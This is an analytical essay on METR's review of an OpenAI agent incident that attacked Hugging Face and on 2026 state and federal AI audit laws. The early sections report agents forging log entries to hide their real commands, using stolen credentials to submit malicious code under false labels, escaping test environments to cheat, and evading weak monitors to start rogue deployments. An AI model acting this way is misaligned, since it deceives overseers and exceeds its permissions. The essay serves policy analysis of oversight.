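Nothing in the report suggests that OpenAI chose the first transcripts to mislead anyone. The reviewers had asked for broader data on 3 August, and had offered to continue without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI at first accepted because collecting everything would take much longer, but changed its mind after the test showed how much was missing. If the review had ended after the two days originally planned, the reviewers would have worked from less than a third of the relevant activity.

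On the last visit, the reviewers also found that agents had developed ways to make the log show one command while the computer ran another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contain such false entries. In one, a command should have printed "REAL" and then paused, but the log shows "SPOOFTEST" and no pause. The reviewers noticed only small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler cases, because a good forgery would be hard to detect from the transcript. An auditor of AI agents therefore has to ask whether a log is genuine even if the company hands it over untouched.

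Other records no longer existed. On 6 July, after an earlier security alarm, OpenAI replaced the shared software store with a fresh copy, which OpenAI said erased the messages that agents had left there. The reviewers saw only one transcript from before that date and relied on OpenAI's assurance that they were missing no critical step. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. The reviewers estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to check the clock. Most of the estimates they could check were accurate to within minutes, but one was off by about nine hours. A duty to record the time of each action and to copy a system before wiping it might have prevented these gaps, whereas a legal right to inspect everything would not have.

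Six days was also too short for three people to read the material themselves, since many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments. They gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that accounted for about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. The analyst agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One analyst agent described how an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless label, but it did not make clear that this was deceptive. The reviewers did not notice the model lying in its analysis, but METR could not rule it out.

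### The critics' list of limits

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite the review as an example of how unsettled auditors' authority still is. They describe it as the only external investigation of the breach, carried out by three researchers over six days with seven pre-agreed questions. They say the researchers could not query the main model and OpenAI could redact any non-public information. They add that the incident did not have to be reported under California's SB 53, which defines critical safety incidents narrowly. These details of the review match METR's report, but some look less severe in context.

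METR and Redwood were not the only outside organizations involved. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* names CrowdStrike, a security company, among the external advisers engaged to validate key findings. OpenAI (2026) had already announced CrowdStrike's role on 29 July, in the same update as the METR review. CrowdStrike was advising OpenAI, while METR and Redwood published their own conclusions. Those conclusions do not confirm OpenAI's account, because the reviewers did not see the company's technical report before publication and had no mandate to verify its claims.

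The main model, an internal research prototype, accounted for about 95 percent of the agents involved. OpenAI told the reviewers that its own researchers could not use it either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. Goyal and colleagues leave out this explanation, which makes the refusal look less like special treatment of outsiders. The reviewers could still only study what had already happened. They could not rerun the model under altered conditions, such as a solvable task or a clearer warning, to see which change stopped the misconduct.

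The agreement let METR describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public. The reviewers' private report quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of them in the public version, citing intellectual property, and the reviewers paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context on how the main model had been trained and used. As a partial safeguard for readers, who cannot see what was cut, the public report opens with a statement by the reviewers that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where the text says otherwise.

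METR's account of the drafting is more troubling than the redactions. OpenAI sent several rounds of comments during August, and the reviewers made changes to "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" as well as corrections. They acknowledge worrying that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected their judgement calls about drafting and redaction. They stand by their substantive claims, but a reader cannot tell which sentences would have been blunter without that worry.

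### Deeper access at four companies

METR had obtained broader access earlier in the year, for an assessment that did not concern a single incident. From mid-February to mid-March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents working inside the companies would act against their developers' wishes. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. David Rein, a METR staff member, worked inside Anthropic as a red-teamer. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), he found that agents had wide permissions, that some cloud jobs ran outside the monitoring systems, and that the monitors were trivial to trick. METR concluded that models at the four companies could start small "rogue deployments",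 in which they run for their own ends without permission, but were too clumsy at important steps to do meaningful damage.

METR told its supporters in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that deep access and broad analysis let it describe the limits of the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed. METR has an interest in presenting its work well to funders, but the claim is plausible, because the monitoring gaps that Rein found would have been hard to see from outside the company. Four competitors also accepted the same kind of scrutiny without a law requiring it, which is probably the best evidence that voluntary access can be deep.

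### The promises of 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to host embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work within a company and have closer access to its systems and staff than ordinary auditors do. The developer chooses them and negotiates their terms, as OpenAI did with the four assessors it named in November. Unless a law requires the arrangement, either company can let a contract lapse.

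Anthropic had some experience of this, since Rein's placement came months before the pledge. It has also reported incidents in which its agents escaped test environments to cheat on tasks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In late October, METR's *Featured Research*, a list of its published work, included a 22 September assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 but no report on those incidents. Another organisation may have investigated them, or METR may have work in progress, but the pledge had not yet led to a published METR review like the one of OpenAI.

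Goyal and colleagues describe a trade-off that the pledges leave unresolved. A small group of embedded evaluators can have significant access, while a larger body of third-party auditors would be more independent but see less. Evaluators who work more closely with a developer have more to lose by offending it. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, which removes one source of pressure, but according to its list of published work, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided it with access and tokens (the units developers use to measure model usage). A company that withdrew these would take away much of what METR needs to do its job.

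Signatories to the White House accord of 29 September hire their own auditors, and the accord does not legally require them to keep one. In early December they were still only promising to hire one. An auditor hired under the accord may see a great deal, depending on the contract. The promise of an outside audit does not by itself settle whether the auditor may read raw transcripts or choose which incidents to examine.

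Under the executive order of 2 June, developers can voluntarily give the government access to a model before its release. They do not choose the reviewer, but they decide whether to submit a model and can stop submitting them.

A government tester can lack the access it needs even when a company cooperates. The UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but could not properly check whether the final version of the model's safeguards worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The public therefore had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that they did. Transformer also notes that developers have no obligation to act on what such evaluators find.

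Government agreements can also be hard for outsiders to check. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* reports that the White House has its own AI framework, which it has not published. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has filed freedom of information requests for it, and a group of Democratic senators has demanded to see it. Transformer argues that outside experts could improve the framework and help check whether people follow it, which they cannot do without the text.

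### The case for agreement and the reply

Reviews arranged by agreement can be fast. METR's reviewers began work within hours of signing and published four weeks later, on 26 August. A company in an emergency can call in people it already trusts and give them kinds of access that no legislature would think to list in a law. OpenAI raised the limit on how much data the reviewers could process per minute tenfold, and gave them a version of its model without the usual filters on hacking topics, which had blocked some of their analysis.

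OpenAI's staff also helped willingly. The reviewers did not at first know how the company had assembled the transcripts, and its researchers explained this in conversation. A statute can require employees to attend an interview, but it is harder to make them volunteer information the auditor has not thought to ask for. California said its subpoenas produced little that OpenAI had not already published, while METR received over a thousand transcripts that OpenAI said were unredacted. Legal compulsion did worse in this comparison, although a subpoena from a prosecutor preparing a lawsuit is a more hostile request than a routine audit would be.

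The usual objection is that the company under review decides what the review covers. Readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on LessWrong, an online forum, raised it soon after publication. One complained that the team was far too small and the scope far too narrow, given that agents had taken administrative control of some of OpenAI's own systems. Another praised the reviewers' work but criticized OpenAI's terms, arguing that no other industry would call the report independent when OpenAI could redact it and could decline to invite the reviewers next time. A third pointed out that OpenAI had let the team return twice when the first data proved inadequate.

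The objection about scope is stronger than the one about redaction. METR said the redactions did little to weaken its answers to the seven questions, but even with full cooperation on those questions, the public could not have learned whether the July attack was an isolated event. California later alleged other losses of control, which makes that question more pressing. An outside team with the right to set its own questions could have investigated it in August.

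The case for trust also assumes that the company can refuse access. METR worried about discouraging future invitations because it depends on them. If a statute entitled an outside reviewer to enter after a serious incident, the company could not respond to a blunt report by refusing the next reviewer, though its staff might still become more guarded. The LessWrong reader who criticised OpenAI's terms made a similar proposal. The reader argued that if companies would not voluntarily give a neutral body the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, legislation should compel them to do so once an incident passes a set level of severity.

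METR's own proposals are milder. The Decoder reports that METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in more depth, ideally with independent researchers carrying out or at least reviewing the investigation. Voluntary work can also help prepare for a legal duty. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot of secure access for auditors as one way to let them see non-public information once the law requires it. It discusses the pilot alongside AVERI, an auditing institute led by Miles Brundage that endorsed the Illinois bill and holds that credible audits need this kind of deep, secure access.

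## Who must be audited, and by whom, under the laws and bills of 2026

As of December 2026, Illinois is still the only American state that requires frontier developers to hire an outside auditor. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require only publication and reporting. California has also passed two laws about auditors. SB 813 sets up a state designation for expert verifiers, and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. The FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill, would go further than any of these laws. The European Union relies mainly on its own officials.

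| Law or bill | Developers covered | Start | Outside check | Who may do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | January 2026 | None required | Developer's choice |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Nearly the same | January 2027 | None required | Developer's choice |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | January 2028 (audits) | Yearly compliance audit | Competent third party; no licence |
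| California SB 813 | None | Criteria due by January 2028 | None required | IVOs that the state designates |
| California AB 1405 | None; it regulates auditors | January 2029 | None required | Registered auditors |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), large developers | Over 10^26 operations, $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | One year after enactment | Yearly compliance audit | Competent third party; no licence |
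| FRONTIER Act (bill), very large developers | Over 10^26 operations, $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | One year after the first usable IVO licence | Continuing assessment of adequacy, as well as the compliance audit | Federally licensed IVO |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models; strictest duties presumed above 10^25 operations | August 2025 | Evaluation by the Commission if it chooses | Commission staff or experts it appoints |

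### The laws already passed

The three state laws on frontier developers follow one template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York require developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risk, but not to hire an auditor, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A company could presumably meet that requirement by briefly describing testers it chose itself. OpenAI has endorsed the template as the basis for a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

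The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds an audit requirement for any frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The developer must retain a third party every year to audit its compliance with section 10 of the act, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

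Besides reviewing the company's frontier AI framework, an auditor under section 10 must check whether the company published a report before each release, sent the state its summaries of the risks from internal use, and avoided materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The audit does not cover the duty to report critical safety incidents, which is in section 15. An auditor could therefore find that a developer followed its own incident procedure without checking whether the developer reported the incident to the state within the required 72 hours.

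In Illinois, the duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor begin on the same day, so the first auditors may have only a few months of conduct to examine under the Illinois rules. The act sets no deadline for finishing the first audits.

Illinois requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and to have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, but it does not license them. An accounting firm that has hired two or three such experts on contract might qualify. Because the standards for this work are still new, a court has little basis for deciding whether a poor audit fell short of "generally accepted" ones.

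California will instead designate auditors, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), without requiring developers to hire them. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. The criteria must cover technical expertise, conflicts of interest and freedom from the assessed company's control. In a lawsuit over harm from a model, an audit to a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. An earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission for AI safety, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), which names Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, as the bill's source. Virginia also has an IVO law, which imposes no requirements either, according to DLA Piper's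 *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

AB 1405 is stricter about who may work as an auditor, though it starts later. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering, according to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Applicants give the agency their business details, qualifications, methods and the standards they apply. The agency does not test their competence, and the register must include a notice that listing is not an endorsement. A voluntary audit of compliance with SB 53 would probably count as a covered audit, but an audit under the Illinois act probably would not, because registrants must list the *California* laws under which they work.

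The EU's AI Act gives a public authority some of the work that Illinois gives a private auditor. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The act presumes such risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the developer does not choose them. But the act does not require a yearly audit, so Cooley groups parts of it with the disclosure laws of California and New York.

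### Large and very large developers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts frontier developers by their total revenue and total AI spending over the previous 36 months, including those of their affiliates. A large developer has both more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending. A very large developer has both more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending.

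The federal bill's thresholds cover different companies from those in Illinois. Suppose a start-up spends $3 billion on AI over three years and earns $90 million. The federal bill would require an audit, but Illinois would not, because the start-up's yearly revenue is far below $500 million. Illinois would require an audit of a software company with $600 million in yearly sales that spends $400 million on a single frontier model, but the federal bill would not. Neither would require an audit of a company that spends $20 billion on training before it sells anything. This gap matters because the July attack on Hugging Face came from models that were being tested. Congress could close it by applying the audit duty to any frontier developer that meets the spending threshold.

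The federal bill would require large developers to have a yearly compliance audit, starting one year after enactment or 90 days after they qualify as large developers, whichever is later. Its wording on who may be the auditor is almost the same as in Illinois. The audit is narrower, because the federal auditor checks only whether the developer followed its own framework. The bill would also require a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to set minimum requirements for frameworks, which should make it harder for a company to pass by promising very little.

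Very large developers would also have to hire an IVO, in addition to undergoing this audit. That duty would begin a year after the Under Secretary first licensed an IVO with room for a client, and would never begin if no IVO were licensed. If Congress passed the bill on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 28 August and the compliance audits by 1 March 2028. If the first IVO with room for a client got its licence in January 2028, these developers would have until January 2029 to hire one.

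This division of the work came out of criticism of a June draft, the Great American AI Act. That draft would have required large developers to have IVOs audit them twice a year, according to *A View from DC*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The July bill gives most covered companies a simpler check and keeps the IVOs for the largest.

### What an IVO would judge

The bill requires "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A catastrophic risk is roughly a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

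This amounts to comparing expected values, and the result can depend on a small difference in the estimated chance of an attack. Suppose a model will bring benefits worth $20 billion, and the only danger is an attack that would do $1 trillion of damage. An IVO that puts the chance of the attack at 1 percent would calculate an expected loss of $10 billion and pass the model, while one that puts it at 3 percent would calculate $30 billion and fail it. No test can tell 1 percent from 3 percent for an event that has never happened. The IVO would also have to put deaths and profits on the same scale, which the bill does not provide. Two honest IVOs with the same records could therefore reach opposite verdicts, which gives a developer a reason to look for the more optimistic one.

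The reporting procedure is stronger than the standard. An IVO decides how often to report, but it must do so at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. OpenAI, by contrast, sent METR several rounds of comments before METR's review came out. Under the bill, the developer would not receive an official report before the government did, though nothing in the text prevents informal discussion beforehand.

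The developer then has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will respond to any recommended corrections, and the IVO has seven days to give an opinion on whether the response is adequate. If the IVO concludes that new information undermines an earlier favourable finding, it must issue a supplemental report within seven days. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment, for instance after an incident or to see whether someone else can reproduce the findings. The bill does not itself require the developer to adopt every correction, but the licensing regulations must cover when corrective action becomes mandatory.

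### Licences and lawsuits

To get a licence, an applicant would submit a plan describing its tests and metrics, the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors, and how it will keep the tests and metrics up to date and handle corrective action. The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. Expert panels could advise on particular risks.

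King's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* defends this arrangement because it avoids fixing technical standards in a statute, and traces it to the "regulatory markets" that Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in 2023. Fathom makes the same case and adds that competition would lead verifiers to improve their methods. The flexibility is valuable because the methods for testing AI agents change every few months. But the verifiers' customers are the companies they assess, and a company may prefer a verifier who is quick and agreeable to one who finds more faults.

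The revocation rules are the main counterweight. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if its plan was materially misleading, if it departed seriously from the plan or broke its duties under the bill, if it lost its independence, or if its methods became obsolete. An IVO also loses its licence if models it verified turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it shows that it had identified the weakness and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make.

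This gives an IVO a good reason to write down its doubts, since it could lose the business over a weakness it didn't report. The threat works best for weaknesses that show up soon, such as a monitoring system that misses escaped agents, and much less well for rare catastrophes. If an IVO overlooks a danger that has a 1-in-100 chance of causing an accident each year, it has about a 90 percent chance of getting through ten years without the accident that would expose its mistake. Regulators would need to reproduce some assessments themselves, which the extra assessments let them do.

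The office with that job would start with very little. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a LessWrong post, makes this criticism, and the bill's text largely supports it. The bill creates the Under Secretary's post in its definitions section, in a clause that has the Secretary of Commerce fill it. It provides for fees from large developers, but only to cover the cost of running their registration, and it has no dedicated funding for licensing IVOs or checking their work.

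Private lawsuits would add little pressure on IVOs. A licensed IVO would be immune from federal and state claims for losses that result from a catastrophic risk of a model it assessed. The only exception is a federal claim for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Under the bill, an IVO that acted consistently with its legal duties cannot have committed wilful misconduct. The bill takes its definition of misconduct from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medicines.

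Some immunity is arguably reasonable, because a verifier that charges a few million dollars could not survive a claim for billions, and insurers might refuse to cover it. Without protection there may be no IVOs. But the bill grants more immunity than that argument requires. If an AI agent destroyed $2 billion of a hospital group's equipment without hurting anyone, the group could recover nothing from the IVO, even with proof that the IVO deliberately hid the danger, because the exception covers only death and injury. On one reading, the immunity applies only to harm large enough to be catastrophic, so the same IVO could be sued over $5 million of damage but not over $2 billion. Congress could avoid both results by capping damages for negligence and keeping full liability for deliberate concealment.

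The immunity does not extend to developers, or to auditors who perform only the compliance audit.

### When the developer chooses and pays

In all the American audit schemes, the developer chooses its reviewer and normally pays it. To limit the risk of bias, Illinois and the federal compliance audit rules both prohibit the developer and reviewer from having a financial interest in each other. They also prohibit the developer from making the payment, or its amount, depend on the results.

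The payment rule stops a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report, but an auditor could still lose later contracts over a harsh one. Suppose an audit costs $3 million a year and the auditor hopes to keep the client for ten years. A harsh first report would not affect that year's fee, but it would put the remaining $27 million at risk. Neither text limits how long an auditor may serve or prevents a developer from replacing one after a bad report. A developer could also ask several firms how strictly they would interpret "substantially complied" before hiring one.

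The ban on financial interests clearly bars an auditor from owning shares in the developer. It is unclear whether the ban covers other business ties, because neither text defines "financial interest". For example, an accounting firm might earn $3 million from the audit while its consulting arm earns $60 million a year helping the same developer sell software, which would give the firm an obvious reason to keep the developer happy.

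California's AB 1405 would handle this case better. It bars an audit if any financial, business, employment or other relationship could reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence, and it bars auditors from reviewing systems they helped to build. Individuals may not negotiate for a job with the company while auditing it, or audit work for which they had material responsibility at the company in the previous 12 months. An earlier version, shown on the CalMatters page, would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit. The final act dropped this, so an auditor can begin negotiating for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

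The act treats licensed accountants differently, deeming them to meet its independence rules if they follow their profession's own standards. The accounting firm with the $60 million contract would therefore mostly be held to those standards. This makes some sense because accountants already have detailed rules on conflicts and a board that can discipline them. But those rules were developed around financial statements, and it is not obvious that they fit a reviewer of dangerous models.

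Strict independence rules can also exclude the most knowledgeable auditors. If a regulator counted the free usage that AI companies give METR as a financial interest, METR might not qualify to audit the companies it has studied most closely. A sensible rule would let reviewers accept the access they need for the work and require them to disclose everything else they receive.

The federal bill bans contingent fees for the compliance auditor but not for the IVO. This is odd, because the IVO's judgement about acceptable risk is easier to influence than the auditor's work, which is mostly checking conduct against a document. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on conflicts of interest and disclosure of funding, and could ban contingent fees for IVOs there. California's SB 813 puts the rule in the statute, allowing an IVO to take payment at reasonable market rates from the company it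 assesses, but not on terms that depend on the result.

Even a perfect payment rule would leave the risk of capture, in which a reviewer comes to serve the companies it is supposed to judge. Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, describes its targets as a "handful of companies" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). If five companies need IVOs and five IVOs have licences, each IVO may depend on one client for nearly all its income from assessments. It is hard to see how such an IVO could be independent of the AI industry, as its licence requires, unless the regulations treat assessment fees as harmless.

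Under the bill, GAO would report each year on how many IVOs are licensed, whether they could meet demand, and anything that threatened their independence. The reports would help Congress notice a captured market, but GAO could only recommend changes.

A more direct remedy is to stop developers from choosing their auditors. The state could assign each company an auditor from an approved list and pay the auditor from a charge on the whole industry. Illinois already requires each large developer to pay a share of the cost of administering its act. But the state would have to judge which auditors were competent, and it could assign a company one who did not understand its systems. A milder change would be to appoint auditors for a fixed term and bar companies from dismissing them early, which would remove much of the pressure in the $27 million example.

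### What the FRONTIER Act would do to state law

Section 9 of the federal bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The auditing area expressly includes duties to give an auditor access to models, training data or other technical material.

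The word "new" might mean obligations that go beyond the federal ones, or obligations that states create after the bill becomes law. On the first reading, the Illinois audit would lose force at least where it goes further than the federal audit, as it does in covering release reports and internal-use summaries. On the second, the whole Illinois act could survive, because it dates from July 2026. The ban covers enforcing state laws as well as adopting them, which favours the first reading. So does the sponsors' stated aim of a single national standard. A court would have to decide, though adding a sentence to the bill could settle the question in advance.

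The two Californian laws on auditors would probably survive on either reading, because SB 813 places no duties on developers and AB 1405 regulates auditors. The federal bill also lets states protect minors, apply general laws that do not target AI developers, and set rules for their own purchases. A state that lost its audit law might therefore still refuse to buy models from unaudited developers.

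Illinois has planned for a federal audit law. Its act directs a state agency to designate federal rules that are at least substantially equivalent to the state's, including on independent audits. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rules and count as complying with the state's. If it breaks the federal rules, it also breaks Illinois law. This would prevent most of the kind of duplication that GAO found among grantees while keeping the state's power to enforce, so it weakens the argument that only preemption can spare companies several audits. However, each state would need its own such clause, and another state could pass an audit law without one.

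Preemption has also drawn some of the sharpest criticism of the bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to it, and to the lack of any route for whistleblowers to report violations. The June draft did protect employees and contractors who reported breaches of federal AI law, according to DLA Piper. Without such protection, a frightened employee is less likely to tell auditors which records are missing.

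The bill may not pass in this form. The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then lapse. The sponsors can reintroduce the text, but it will need a new number and have to start again in committee. The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and the support of OpenAI, but groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed the June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), and the July revision kept the preemption.

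## Whether the duty belongs in statute, regulation or agreement

A city that accepts a federal grant agrees to be audited, and it can read the terms in advance and decline the grant. A frontier developer that funds its training runs with investors' money has made no such agreement, so only a law or its own consent can oblige it to keep records or show them to an auditor.

A grant supplies consent to an audit and limits the auditor to records that bear on the grant. If a clause copied from the grant laws were applied to a developer that takes no public money, a court would have to decide what the "pertinent" records must be pertinent to. An AI law therefore has to name a subject, such as catastrophic risk or compliance with the developer's framework. The government can also stop paying a grantee that refuses an audit, but a legislature has to create a penalty to put similar pressure on such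 a developer.

Grant audits also differ in purpose, since they protect the government's own money, while audits of AI developers would protect people whom a model might harm. In this respect AI developers are closer to the diagnostic kit makers that GAO discussed in 1976, and GAO did ask for legislation covering those makers.

The FRONTIER Act would bring back something like a bargain. Under the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, a large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a yearly disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts. Congress could add a promise to admit auditors, and the company would then accept the audit as a condition of doing business. But the company could refuse only by giving up frontier models, so its obligation would still come from the statute.

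Consent alone can produce good results for a time, and several developers gave reviewers deep access in 2026. Any of them could have declined.

### How much the statute has to say

Every regulation needs a statute to authorize it, so the practical choice is how much detail to put in the statute and how much to leave to the agency.

For forty years, Congress could write vague statutes at fairly little risk. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, from a 1984 case, courts had to accept an agency's permissible reading of an ambiguous statute, even if they would have read the text differently. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges must now find the best reading themselves. They may give weight to the agency's view, especially where it rests on factual expertise, but they can no longer accept it just because the statute is ambiguous.

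*Loper Bright* was about who pays for outside monitors. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) explains that federal fisheries law lets regulators make boats carry observers and names three groups that may have to bear the cost. Atlantic herring boats were not among them, but the National Marine Fisheries Service made them pay for monitors anyway, and fishing companies sued. An AI law that provided for audits without settling who pays could lead to a similar lawsuit.

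Agencies still have wide discretion when Congress expressly grants it. If a statute is best read as delegating a choice to an agency, the court checks only that the agency stayed within the delegation and reasoned properly. A district court applied this test to the companion case, *Relentless*, and upheld the monitoring rule without deferring to the Service. According to Bloomberg Law's *Fishermen’s Case That Overturned Chevron Sees Agency Rule Upheld*, Judge William E. Smith relied on a clause that lets the Service issue rules it deems "necessary and appropriate" for managing the fishery.

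The dispute continued in January 2026, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argued on appeal that a catch-all clause cannot support such a burdensome way of shifting costs (*U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Relentless Inc. v. Department of Commerce First Circuit*, 2026). A broad delegation may be enough, but one sentence from Congress on who pays would have avoided years of litigation.

A developer could bring a similar challenge under the FRONTIER Act. Section 3, the bill's rulemaking section, never mentions a developer's everyday records. If the Under Secretary wanted developers to keep their AI agents' logs for a year, she would have to rely on her power to set minimum requirements for frameworks, or on a catch-all for "any other rules reasonably necessary" to run the IVO system. The developer would answer that a log is not a framework and that the catch-all concerns IVOs. It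 could also quote the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, which calls the rulemaking authority "narrow". The old grant clause in the Occupational Safety and Health Act is better drafted on this point, because it requires recipients to keep whatever records the Secretary prescribes, and courts still respect express delegation of that kind.

Penalties need even clearer wording. Section 5(l) of the bill requires very large developers and IVOs to keep each assessment report and its supporting materials for at least five years. The bill then lists the subsections whose breach can cost a developer up to $1 million a day, but omits (l). This may be a lettering error, because the list includes (k), which only lets state attorneys general sign up to receive reports and imposes no duty on developers. As the text stands, the Attorney General could seek an injunction ordering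 a developer to keep its records, but not the daily penalty, and an injunction is little use once the records are gone. A regulation could hardly fill the gap. Section 4 avoids the problem by penalising any violation of that section.

In *Congress Should Do Something*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2026) found a larger gap in the June draft. Officials could penalise a developer for failing to hire an auditor or open its records, but a developer that did both might not have to act on the auditor's advice. Bullock thought the agency might be able to derive a remedy from its general rulemaking power, but he preferred "a clear statutory enforcement hook" because courts have become sceptical of such readings.

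### Uniform rules and lasting ones

Companies that operate nationwide want one set of rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, says the real question is whether the country has "a harmonized national approach or not" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). GAO made a similar argument for a single audit of grantees.

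A single national audit would require a federal statute, because neither a president nor an agency can override state law without authority from Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes how both have tried to put pressure on the states. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and cut some broadband funds for states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which state laws would give way where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

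But a federal statute does not guarantee a single audit. On 19 November Trahan outlined a revision of the FRONTIER Act that would preserve more protective state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If Congress passes that version, the Illinois audit requirement would probably stand wherever it goes further than the federal one. Developers would avoid duplicate audits only if each state accepted compliance with federal law in place of compliance with its own, as Illinois has offered to do.

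The cost of a patchwork of state laws is hard to judge. CCIA's chief economist estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. It also covers state AI laws of every kind, so it gives little idea of what a second safety audit would cost a few large developers.

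Durability is a stronger argument for statute. In February 2026 Anthropic removed a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A company that pauses alone gives its rivals time to overtake it, so such a promise is hardest to keep when competitors are close. A statute that also binds the rivals removes much of that pressure, and no company can amend it alone.

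An audit law would not have kept the pledge in place, however, because a compliance auditor checks a company against its current framework. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer change its framework as long as it published a justification within 30 days of any material change. The statute can guarantee the audit and any minimum content it requires of frameworks, but the developer decides everything above that minimum.

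Legislatures sometimes repeal their own laws too. Colorado passed a law on algorithmic discrimination in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. The law firm Akerman attributes the repeal to political pressure and a lawsuit, supported by the federal government, from Elon Musk's AI company xAI. The Illinois audit requirement could also be repealed before it begins in 2028, but it has far more support, having passed the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5. Repeal would also need another public vote in the legislature, whereas Anthropic could change its policy by publishing a new version.

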